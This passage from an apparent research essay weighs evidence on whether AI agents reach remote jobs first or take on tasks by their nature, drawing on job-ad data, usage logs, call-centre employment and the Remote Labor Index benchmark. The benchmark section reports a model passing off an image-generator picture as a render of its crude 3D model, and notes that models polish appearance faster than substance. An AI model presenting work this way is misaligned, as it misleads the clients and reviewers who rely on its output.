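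The pattern also mostly disappears when Gallacher groups the jobs differently. It is not significant across the 22 major occupational groups, and there is no clear relationship across industries or cities after adjusting for pay. Baldwin and Okubo found signs that remote work and automation are complements, and Gallacher reads the occupational result as the opposite. But Baldwin and Okubo's study covered the pandemic and used an older measure of automation. Gallacher's main variables all describe what could happen to a job, so they can't show whether agents reached remote workers first.

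### Jobs that separate the two positions

Jobs that are often remote but whose output is hard to check, or that are on site but whose output is easy to check, are a more useful test than web development, which both positions expect agents to take on early. Schubert reports the share of full-time US job advertisements that offered remote or hybrid work in the year to September 2024, for occupations with at least 5,000 advertisements. No occupation reached half, so "often remote" here means only that an occupation is high on the list. Whether its output is easy to check is a matter of judgement.

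| Occupation | Advertisements offering remote or hybrid work | Written output that is cheap to check | Prediction if remoteness decides | Prediction if the task decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web developers | 23% | Yes | Early | First |
| Actuaries | 43% | Written, but slow to check | First | After web developers |
| Insurance underwriters | 31% | Written, but slow to check | Early | After web developers |
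| Mental health counselors | 29% | No | Early | Late |
| Receptionists | Not in the top 20 | Bookings and forms only | Late | Bookings early, greeting visitors late |
| Janitors | Not in the top 20 | No | Late | Late |

Anyone can rerun an actuary's calculation, but it may take decades to learn whether the assumption about how long customers will live was right. A supervisor can compare an underwriter's decision with the company's rules in minutes, but can't tell whether the price was right until claims come in. If the nature of the task decides, agents should take over the comparison with the rules well before the pricing, whether underwriters work at home or in the office.

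Schubert also ranks occupations by how often their advertisements mention generative AI. Only five of the twenty most remote occupations are also among the twenty that mention AI most: technical writers, writers and authors, web developers, and two categories of software developer. All five produce text or code. Computer programmers lead the AI ranking, with 8.5% of advertisements mentioning it, but aren't on the remote list. Actuaries, underwriters and counselors are on the remote list but not the AI list, so fewer than 1% of their advertisements mention AI. This favours the view that the nature of the task decides, although the figures measure demand for people with AI skills before coding agents were common, not work that companies have handed to agents.

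Comparisons within an occupation give less support to the view that the nature of the task decides. About 16% of advertisements for remote technical writing jobs mention generative AI, compared with 6.1% of all technical writing advertisements. Since 30% of the advertisements are for remote jobs, the rate for on-site jobs must be about 2%. If only the task mattered, the two rates should be similar.

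But they may not be doing the same work. A technical writer at a software company has a different job from one at a factory, and some of the remote advertisements may come from AI developers hiring people to write training examples. That could also explain the even larger gap for interpreters, where 20% of remote advertisements mention AI, against 3% of all advertisements. There is no such gap for developers of systems software, where 1.5% of remote advertisements and 1.7% of all advertisements mention AI.

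Receptionists seem at first to support the view that remoteness decides which work goes to AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed about 14,000 US workers between August 2025 and May 2026 for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks used generative AI at work, a smaller share than among maids and housekeepers, although the predicted share based on their exposure to AI was 54%. Among bank tellers, 18% used it, compared with a predicted 52%.

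But clerical workers who are often remote also fall short. Insurance claims clerks, for whom 26% of job advertisements offer remote work, reached 34% against a predicted 61%. Customer service representatives, also predicted to reach 61%, reached 30%. Bick and colleagues suggest that standardised procedures, compliance rules and confidential data hold these workers back, along with limited technical skills or weak incentives. These obstacles would apply both at home and at the office.

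The survey also asked about workers' own use of AI. If a clinic installs an AI agent to answer its phones, the receptionist may truthfully report using no AI, so the 7.6% figure is weak evidence on whether agents are replacing receptionists. Counts of agents have the opposite bias. The agent configurations published on GitHub, a site for sharing code, come mostly from technically skilled early adopters, according to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026).

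The survey by Bick and colleagues suggests that the task alone does not decide whether people use AI. Knowing which task a person does explains only about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Adding who the person is raises this to 44%, which means some people use AI for most of their tasks while others with the same tasks use it for none.

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, found something similar in 35 European countries. Exposure strongly predicts which workers use AI, but the relationship is stronger among skilled workers, among employees with more say in how their organisation runs, and in more digitalised countries. Both studies concern workers' use of generative AI, so the figures may not apply to agents that a company installs. Still, they suggest that the task limits what AI can do, while people and organisations affect how soon it is adopted. Remote work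 could affect that timing through the organisation.

### When remote work changes the task

Defenders of the remote-work argument can reasonably reply that going remote can make a task written and checkable. In the invoice example, the buyer stated the rule about part deliveries aloud in 2019 and put it in a labelled ticket in 2021. O*NET would describe the clerk's task in the same words in both years, so an exposure score based on those descriptions can't reflect the change.

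Schubert calls this channel "workflow restructuring" and includes the ways remote firms found to check quality from a distance. Wei makes a related point about AI, that preparation can make a task easier to check, as when somebody writes the tests before the code. Even Autor and colleagues allowed for this in 2003, when they cited the economist Herbert Simon and noted that machines can often do a seemingly difficult manual task if people first control the environment around it. A ticket queue gives office work a somewhat similar controlled environment.

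The reply also affects how economists should compare firms. Suppose two firms each settle 1,000 invoice disputes a year, 200 of them in writing. One goes remote and by 2022 settles 700 in writing, while the other reaches 300. Both then buy an agent that can handle 60% of written disputes, so it takes over 420 at the remote firm and 180 at the other. An economist who adjusts for the number of written disputes will find no effect of remote work, because the agent handles the same 60% at both firms. But the remote firm handed over 240 more disputes, and going remote may be the reason. Economists can safely adjust for the number of written disputes only if they use counts from before the pandemic.

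The reply is more convincing about remote work putting things in writing than about it making them checkable. Moving therapy to video makes a session easier to record, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the patient is getting better. In-person work can also produce records, as when banks document branch tellers' transactions for auditors. The reply therefore applies mainly to office work that used to rely on conversation and whose results somebody can check fairly quickly once the request is in writing.

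To decide between the positions, researchers would need to test two links separately. The first is whether going remote caused firms to write more down, which they could test by counting tickets and documents at firms that were equally digital in 2019 but went remote to different degrees. The second is whether those additional records led firms to use agents more. Schubert's design estimates the overall effect of remote hiring on hiring for AI skills, so it can't by itself show that records were the channel. If firms that went remote kept no better records than the others, Deming's argument about containers would lose its main mechanism, even if remote firms do adopt AI faster.

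On-site offices with thorough records offer another test. A hospital billing department whose staff never worked from home may have records of claims, rules and decisions as complete as a remote insurer's. If both adopt agents at about the same time, location matters little once the records exist. If the hospital adopts them later, researchers would still have to rule out privacy rules and small budgets before attributing the delay to location. Remote counselors offer the opposite test, because their work is done at a distance but is hard to check. If companies replaced them with agents as early as they replaced web developers, and replaced counselors in clinics much later, that would be strong evidence against the task explanation.

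## Where AI agents have been put to work so far

Until somebody runs such comparisons, the best evidence is where people have already set agents to work. Several data sets now record this, but each covers only the customers of one service or the members of one community, so a pattern that appears in several of them is more trustworthy than any single figure.

### The instructions people write for agents

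*Who Delegates to AI?*, a paper by three researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, attempts a detailed breakdown of agent use by occupation, based on "skill" files on GitHub. A skill file contains written instructions that an agent follows whenever a certain job comes up, such as preparing a weekly sales report. Because writing one takes some effort, a skill file is better evidence that someone has handed over a task than a chat log, which may only show someone trying out the software.

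In July 2026, public GitHub pages held about 3.8 million of these files from roughly 196,000 accounts. The researchers discarded files they couldn't retrieve, very short descriptions, duplicates, languages other than English and skills unrelated to work, which left about 888,000. A small language model then converted the description in each file into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for nearly 18,000 task descriptions in O*NET. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the researchers could score how closely any skill matched any task. They call the result for each occupation the Agentic Adoption Index:

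Index = sum over the occupation's tasks of (importance of the task × its average similarity to all the skills)

The importance weights come from O*NET's surveys and add up to one within each occupation. Scores run from 0.04 to 0.19 across 748 occupations and are useful mainly for ranking them. Computer programmers rank highest, followed by software testers, management analysts, software developers and computer user support specialists. Oral surgeons rank lowest, just below podiatrists and tapers (who finish the joints between plasterboard sheets). Roofers, dentists and bartenders are also in the bottom twenty.

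Because the index averages similarity over every skill, a task that slightly resembles all of them can outscore one that closely matches thousands. Suppose 10,000 skills match one of a paralegal's tasks almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.8, and the other 878,000 have a similarity of 0.05. The task scores about 0.058. A management task described in general office language, with a similarity of 0.12 to everything, would score twice as high even if nobody had written a skill for it. This may be why industrial production managers, who run factories, rank seventh. The index therefore measures how much an occupation resembles what GitHub users typically automate, which is related to, but not the same as, how many agents do its work.

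The other difficulty is that the data comes from GitHub. Programmers habitually publish the skills they write there, but a bookkeeper who sets up an agent inside a company's accounting system leaves no public trace. The researchers repeated the analysis on about 53,000 skills from a marketplace for Manus, another AI agent, and got much the same results. The findings are therefore not peculiar to GitHub, but they could still be biased towards early adopters.

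The researchers also compared their index with the computerisation risks that Frey and Osborne estimated before language models existed and published in a journal in 2017. They counted the occupations that were both in the top half of the index and rated high-risk by Frey and Osborne, then divided by the number in either group. The result was 0.33, which is about what chance would produce, though the researchers read it as a sign that the two groups are mostly distinct. If each group held 374 of the 748 occupations and the two scores were unrelated, about 187 occupations would fall in both groups and 561 in at least one, and 187 divided by 561 is 0.33. So the old risk scores don't help predict where agents go, in either direction. For example, Frey and Osborne rated both tapers and technical writers as high-risk, but only technical writers score high on the new index.

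The index doesn't measure where people work, but its ranking differs from Schubert's list of the most remote occupations in much the same way as job advertisements that mention AI do. Actuaries, insurance underwriters and mental health counselors are on Schubert's list but miss the index's top twenty, while computer programmers, who lead the index, aren't on the list. The index also correlates better with a score for how well an occupation's tasks suit reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward (0.56), than with a measure of what language models could speed up with suitable software (0.47) or with observed use of Claude, mostly in conversation (0.26). This is roughly what Wei and Karpathy would expect, because reinforcement learning needs results that can be scored. However, a sample full of software skills would favour computer work whatever the cause, and the comparison can't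 remove that bias.

Better-paid occupations score higher on the index among jobs that usually require a bachelor's degree or less, but lower among those that require a master's degree or more, even after the researchers adjust for what AI tools can do. They can't tell whether these highly educated professionals are unable to write their work down or would rather not. The second possibility matters to Deming's argument because senior professionals may have enough say over their work to keep their routines unwritten, even at a remote firm.

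Developers build tools that let agents use other software, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 MCP tools and found that 67% were for software development and IT. Almost all the occupations with no tools were ones that people do away from computers. Tools that let an agent take actions mostly serve jobs with moderate stakes, but high-stakes financial occupations had many more of these tools than that pattern predicts. Tools for other high-stakes work usually cover its safer parts. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

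### Delegated work and chat

Counts of files and tools show what people have built. Usage logs from AI companies come closer to showing what people do, as long as they separate delegation from conversation. Microsoft's best-known research on this covers conversations with its Copilot assistant, which were mostly about information work, so it provides little evidence about agents.

For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular analysis of how people use its model Claude, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to rate how much each session left to Claude's own judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in the chat app and Cowork, an agent for general office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people in Claude Code delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For example, the median session that produced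 a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat app or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The gap shrank but remained when both groups used the same model.

The blog post is a useful example because the task, the written form and probably the author's location are the same in both cases, and only the product differs. But Anthropic's split is imperfect because grouping Cowork with chat hides some delegated office work. The roughly 9,700 Claude users it surveyed are also far from typical of the workforce, since computer and mathematical jobs make up about 30% of respondents but 4% of US employment.

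OpenAI's products separate chatbot use from agent use more cleanly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, in three groups of users over the four weeks to 11 June 2026.

| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of all the text they generated |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
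| People with company accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The figures in the second column are much larger than those in the first because people who use Codex use it heavily. Software led in every group, partly because OpenAI first released Codex as a command-line tool for developers. At companies with good data on job titles, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their AI text in Codex, the average data analyst 15.2%, and the average person in a legal job 1.9%.

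Legal staff inside OpenAI adopted agents much faster. In January 2026, Codex accounted for almost none of the text generated by employees in functions such as legal and recruiting. Its share rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. Legal work itself did not change that spring, but the tools improved, and OpenAI ran training sessions and encouraged every department to use them. Johnston and colleagues argue that if model capability alone decided adoption, use would look similar wherever the same model is available. They attribute the differences to context, including whether an agent can reach the relevant files, what managers expect, and whether the company has a way to review the work.

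This is the strongest support in the usage data for people who think a firm's organisation matters. It doesn't support the case for remote work in particular, because a company can connect an agent to its files and train its lawyers without anybody having worked from home. OpenAI is also an unusual employer, because its staff know the tools well and can use them without limit. The same caution applies to Anthropic, where Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. The company also closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts, so agents had spread well beyond its engineers.

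The most recent broad data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from millions of users to more than 400 AI models. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) estimate that it handles about 2% of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. They count a response as agentic if it ends with the model calling a software tool, such as one that runs code or queries a database. Agentic responses made up 8.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later. Over that year, agentic tokens grew about two hundredfold and all other tokens grew almost sixfold.

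OpenRouter also sorted a small sample of requests by type between June and October 2026. Coding took 33.2% of tokens, and "agent tasks", such as carrying out workflows and planning several steps, took 33.3%. Data extraction took 6.4%, and classification and other tasks took the rest. Agent and coding requests are five or six times as long as the others, so they account for only about a quarter of requests. The label "agent tasks" describes how the software worked but not the field it worked in. It would cover both an agent that settles invoices and one that books clinic appointments, so a third of the tokens can't be assigned to any occupation.

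### Sectors of the economy

A company's logs cover only its own customers, so an official survey better shows how AI use varies across sectors. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The 5.4% that Deming quotes for early 2024 comes from this survey. The rate then ranged from 1.4% in construction and in agriculture to about 18% in the information sector, which includes software and media companies.

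Information is also one of the sectors where home working is most common, so the ranking fits both positions equally well. A sector with plenty of digital work but little home working, or the reverse, would be a better test. The survey question doesn't separate agents from chatbots, and these early figures predate coding agents, so they are reliable evidence of which sectors started using AI in general first but only suggestive about agents.

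Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) lists law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers and trucking companies among the 58. The companies were all Anthropic customers, chosen for variety, so their answers can't show how common these changes are. Contractors at these companies, especially offshore ones, came under pressure before employees did, as the outsourcing mechanism predicts.

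### Customer support

Customer support is the best case for separating the effects of remote work from those of other changes, because companies moved it away from their offices long before the pandemic. To send calls to India or the Philippines, a company had to write scripts, record calls, define when a complaint was resolved and agree on a price for handling each one. Deming attributes these preparations to home working, but customer support had largely completed them by 2020.

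The workers who took over the calls, in Manila for example, were an ocean away from the customers and the client companies, but at least before the pandemic they usually worked in large offices with a supervisor nearby. If AI agents reach customer support early, the reasons could include distance from the client, written procedures and a price per call, while working at home is a less likely reason.

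AI was first used in customer support to help the staff who answer calls. One study found that it raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15%, with the largest gains for less experienced staff, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the Philippine economist JC Punongbayan. AI agents that deal with customers directly offer a larger saving. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a human handles it and pennies when an AI agent does. The essay attributes slow adoption to technology that wasn't yet good enough and to callers who prefer people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that customer support jobs would be "totally gone", according to Sellers (2026) in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

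Call-centre jobs have declined, but slowly. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show headcount lower than a year earlier, and the most recent shows the steepest fall. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while the other jobs kept growing.

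That divergence is better evidence of AI's effect than the decline itself, because a general slump or a turn against offshoring would probably have hit other office work too. But the evidence still rests on timing, and other things changed after 2022. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and customers have moved towards apps and self-service pages that don't need AI agents.

Philippine figures seem to contradict Revelio's. The country's industry association reported that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. In August 2026, the Fortune headline on Rogelberg's (2026) *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* described overseas call-centre employment as "still skyrocketing". Both sets of figures can be right, because the association's count covers one country and one calendar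 year and includes back-office work such as processing medical claims. For example, a client that closes an American call centre and sends half of its remaining calls to Manila reduces call-centre employment worldwide while raising it in the Philippines.

Punongbayan adds that industry totals can't isolate the effect of AI, since hiring might have been stronger without it. The Philippine industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, which Punongbayan sees partly as a correction of over-ambitious forecasts. American proposals to discourage offshoring give clients another reason to hold back.

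In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 by early 2026, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. A consultancy quoted there suspects that the real fall is nearer 10%. It also puts annual staff turnover at 30% to 45%, so the workforce can shrink without many layoffs. At 36% a year, for example, a centre loses about 3% of its staff every month, and would be a tenth smaller in under four months if it stopped replacing them.

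Some companies have cut support staff faster. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let it reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company moved some of them to other jobs. Salesforce sells support agents to other businesses, so Benioff had a commercial reason to play up the number, but it is a specific claim about his own company's headcount.

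In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to keep up. In August the bank apologised, said it had not properly assessed whether it needed the roles, and let the workers stay. It had counted the calls the bot answered but had apparently paid less attention to those that still reached people. Forty-five jobs is a tiny sample, but any company could make the same error with work that arrives in a queue.

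Customer support shows that agents take on work that companies have already scripted, priced and outsourced, but not that the most distant workers lose work first. The decline in Revelio's data began in rich countries, where higher wages mean that each call an agent handles saves more money, although the companies that Anthropic interviewed had squeezed offshore contractors early. Phone support also suggests that asynchronous writing isn't essential, because callers expect an immediate answer and AI can now hold the conversation. Support suits agents because companies have written down the permitted answers and keep customers' records in a database.

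### Early uses in on-site work

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, which the doctor corrects and signs. Language models made these systems much better from about 2023, before coding agents were common. Consultations are live and mostly in person, so if remote jobs simply went first, clinics would have adopted AI late.

The rule that remote workers go first fails here because writing up a visit is desk work inside an on-site job. The task begins with speech and ends as text, and the doctor who heard the conversation can check the result in a minute or two. Barnett's count of tasks suggested this pattern. The example does little to undermine the claim that written, checkable tasks go first. The drafting software is also closer to a chatbot than to an agent, since nothing enters the record until a person approves it.

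Driverless taxis are harder to fit into either position. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, well before anyone could hand an office task to a language model. Driving is about as far from remote work as a job can be, and Autor and colleagues used it as an example of non-routine work. The cars rely on cameras, radar and laser sensors, maps, and years of recorded and simulated driving, rather than on office records such as ticket queues and shared documents.

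Driverless taxis disprove any general claim that automation reaches remote work before on-site work. The claim about AI agents is narrower, because it covers only software that works through the same screens, files and messages as an office employee. A driverless car is a different system with its own history and costs. Each new city requires mapping, testing and a fleet of cars, whereas a company can give an office agent access to another queue of work in an afternoon. The taxis therefore show that the claim doesn't extend to all automation, but they don't refute it for office agents. They also create remote work, because Waymo has remote staff who respond when a car requests help with a confusing situation.

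Other on-site jobs may follow the same path as taxi driving. *Who Delegates to AI?* cites research that rated tasks by their suitability for reinforcement learning and found high scores for gas plant operators and railroad conductors, whom measures built around language models overlook. Those scores measure what AI could learn, not whether it is being used. The evidence from health care is also inconclusive. Borri and colleagues compared listed companies by how closely their share prices moved with growth in agent use. Among the more sensitive companies, the slowdown in job advertisements was largest in the health industry, but that industry includes drug and equipment makers as well as hospitals, and much of their work is done at desks.

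### Fields side by side

The table ranks the main fields by how far agents have spread, as well as the evidence allows. The entries on remoteness and writing are judgements about typical work in each field, except where they give a figure.

| Field | How remote | How written | How far people use agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Often; 23% of US web developer advertisements offered it | Almost entirely, with tests to check results | Furthest; 67% of MCP tools serve software and IT |
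| Customer support | Far from the client, though often in a call centre | Tickets, chats and scripts, but calls are live | Widely, with modest job losses so far |
| Data analysis | Often | Mostly | Growing; 15% of the average analyst's AI text came from Codex |
| Legal work | Much of it could be | Mostly, but slow to check | Little at most companies, heavily at OpenAI |
| Actuarial work and underwriting | Among the most remote | Mostly, but slow to check | Absent from the GitHub study's top twenty |
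| Medical consultations | Seldom | Only the records | AI drafts notes, which a doctor signs |
| Taxi driving | Never | No | Driverless cars in some cities, but no office-style agents |
| Roofing | Never | No | Almost none |

The pattern favours the view that the type of task determines how early agents take it on. Actuaries and underwriters are the clearest evidence, because they have some of the most remote jobs in the country and handle written material all day, yet agents have apparently reached them later than programmers, who are less often remote. Clinical notes also support this view, since agents have apparently taken them on early even though most clinicians work in person. The evidence would be stronger if the GitHub sample came from people outside the software industry, and if any of these sources recorded whether people were at home when they delegated tasks.

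The evidence from legal work is the most compatible with the other position. The same kind of task, with the same models available, accounts for 2% of the average user's AI text at ordinary companies and most of it at OpenAI. Something about the employer causes that difference, and a firm that went remote in 2020 and moved its files and decisions online might have more of it. Comparing similar employers might settle whether it does, which comparing fields can't.

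## How much remote work can agents finish on their own?

Evidence on where people use agents doesn't show how often the agents finish the job. This weakens the argument about remote work, because moving a task onto a computer only gives agents access to it. An agent can open the files, read the request and send back a result, but the result may be useless. For example, an agent could receive a scanned floor plan by email, just as an architect working from home could, but redrawing the plan so that a builder can use it is harder than opening the scan.

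The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a benchmark to measure how much remote work agents can do. A person can do every project in it remotely, so an agent can't fail because the work needs someone on site.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that didn't suit a standard test, advertised jobs in the rest and hired 358 experienced freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. After checking the samples for completeness and removing private details, they had 240 projects in 23 categories. A few dozen of the projects came from outside Upwork.

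Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and a professional's finished work. The freelancers also reported how long the job took and what it cost. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians are only 11.5 hours and $200, because a few very large jobs raise the averages.

An agent receives the brief and the files, with an instruction to ask no questions, and produces its own version. Three evaluators each compare it with the professional's version and give it a 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 if it is as good as the professional's, or a 3 if it is better. The majority decides the result.

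Automation rate = projects where the AI's work scores 2 or 3 ÷ all projects

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' other checks are better evidence. They audited every AI deliverable that evaluators had passed, and two of them rejudged 50 random projects and found none that an evaluator had wrongly failed.

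The standard is strict in one respect, since a client might accept slightly worse work at a tenth of the price. The test also bans questions, which makes it harder than ordinary freelancing, where people can send a draft and revise it.

### From six projects to fifty-one

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Clients had paid $1,720 for those six, a little over 1% of the total value of the projects, so they were mostly cheap jobs. Mazeika and colleagues found that most successes across all the agents were in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data collection.

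By the middle of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The center's newsletter, *AISN #76*, gave 16.1% for Fable 5. In autumn 2026 the leaderboard at Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, listed Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. The top two models are too close to rank, at 51 and 50 projects, but the best rate has risen more than eightfold in about a year.

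Better models probably account for most of that rise, though some of it may come from better testing. Scale AI's original set-up stopped agents after an hour by default. In the mid-2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. But earlier improvements to the set-up had made little difference. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) noted that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with a longer time limit and more software. Fable 5 later scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of set-up, although its budget was $150 per project rather than $50 because it costs more to run.

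### The engagement ring and the bathroom

In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned to replace its rectangular emerald-cut stone with a marquise cut, a long oval with a point at each end. The project came with a reference photo and a table of specifications. The client asked for a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

Fable 5 produced a ring that looked much better than anything earlier models had made, but the ring still failed. The Center for AI Safety called its rounded prongs, the small claws that grip the stone, low-effort and unprofessional. The points of a marquise stone chip easily, so jewellers often protect them with V-shaped prongs. A jeweller working from the design would probably notice the difference, though a buyer looking at a picture might not.

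Another client supplied a scanned plan of an apartment, with photos and measurements, and asked for an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking bathroom picture, but made it with an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was a crude, misshapen block without surface textures. An architect could not have used the model to move a wall or produce a matching view from the door.

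These failures are subtler than most of the 2025 failures. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Anyone can spot that error, but finding the fake bathroom requires opening the 3D file.

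### Longer projects were not harder

Researchers often describe a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete reliably. This works fairly well for coding, where longer tasks tend to be harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the index, grouping projects by how long they had taken the professional. Success did not fall on longer projects and may have risen slightly.

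Models could not do some short jobs, such as transcribing music from a recording or playtesting a game in real time. They could finish some digital art and coding in minutes, though the same work takes people hours. This fits the view that the nature of the task decides what agents can do, and it complicates the finding by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño that full delegation is most common for tasks of about 12 minutes. Their figure comes from language models' ratings of task descriptions, while the index comes from models attempting the work.

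The evidence that the success rate stays flat as projects get longer is weak, though. Freelancers gave completion times for 84% of the projects, or about 200, and at Fable 5's rate only about 32 of those would be successes. If the Center had split them into five groups by length, each would have had six or seven successes. With numbers that small, a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed, but a steep one would probably still show.

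### An automated judge passed too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with an AI agent as the judge. The judge opened both deliverables in the proper applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge's pass mark so that its results matched the human evaluators' on four earlier models, at about 3%, and then tested it on two models that had not been used to set the pass mark.

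| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to set the pass mark | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, the judge passed about 43 projects and human evaluators passed 15, so at least 28 of the judge's passes were wrong. The judge nearly always ranked the models in the right order, but it greatly understated the difference between the two newest. Opus 4.8 completed a third more projects than GPT-5.5 by human evaluation, but only 5% more by the judge's count.

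The Center's explanation is that evaluating a project takes the same computer skills as doing it. A judge that struggles with 3D software won't open the bathroom model and will be fooled by the picture. The pass mark may also contribute, because the Center set it using weaker models, whose faults were easier to see. Newer models seem to improve the appearance of their work faster than its substance, which is also a warning for people who review agents' work in companies. Only the index's figures from human evaluators reliably measure how much agents can do.

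### Higher scores on office documents

Other benchmarks give very different answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations who have an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a customer's quote from a spreadsheet of prices. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a human's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

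In February 2026 the best model won or tied 74% of the time on GDPval. Later in the year GPT-5.5 reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval.

The same GPT-5.5 completed 6.25% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, though nearly all the work in both benchmarks can be done remotely. The kind of output is a more likely reason for the gap than project length, given the flat line above. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing that ends up in a document or spreadsheet, while projects in the index mostly produce things people look at or listen to. Language models are much better at text than at 3D modeling.

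APEX-Agents, from the recruiting and data company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its 480 tasks take experts about two hours each. The agent has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files. In one task, it must decide whether a data breach exposed personal information under European law, using a folder that also contains another client's documents. An AI grades the answers against a list of facts. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored about 4% on the index. Brand and Burnham suspect that the test set-up held the models back by making them use 79 special tools when they might have done better by writing code. Mercor's professionals also revised tasks to make them harder for AI, so the score may not reflect typical work in these fields.

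### The remote work that the index leaves out

The index's result depends at least as much on which projects were selected as on the models. The largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. Data entry and transcription are among the 23 categories, but Mazeika and colleagues excluded customer service because it involves dealing with clients, project management because it needs a team, and software testing because it often depends on a client's live systems. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so they would have learned little from including them.

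That last decision makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it lowers the automation rate. Suppose 60% of freelance jobs resemble those in the index and agents complete 21% of them, while the other 40% are writing jobs and agents complete 80% of those. The overall rate would be about 45%, more than double the published one. Those shares are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for the real mix. But Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that actual Upwork jobs lean more towards software than the list of categories suggests, and agents are strongest at software.

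The index also covers little of the support, payroll and administrative work that most fully remote employees do, so a low score for designing earbuds or arranging music doesn't mean that agents can't process a payroll. Companies already give agents some of that work, especially in customer support.

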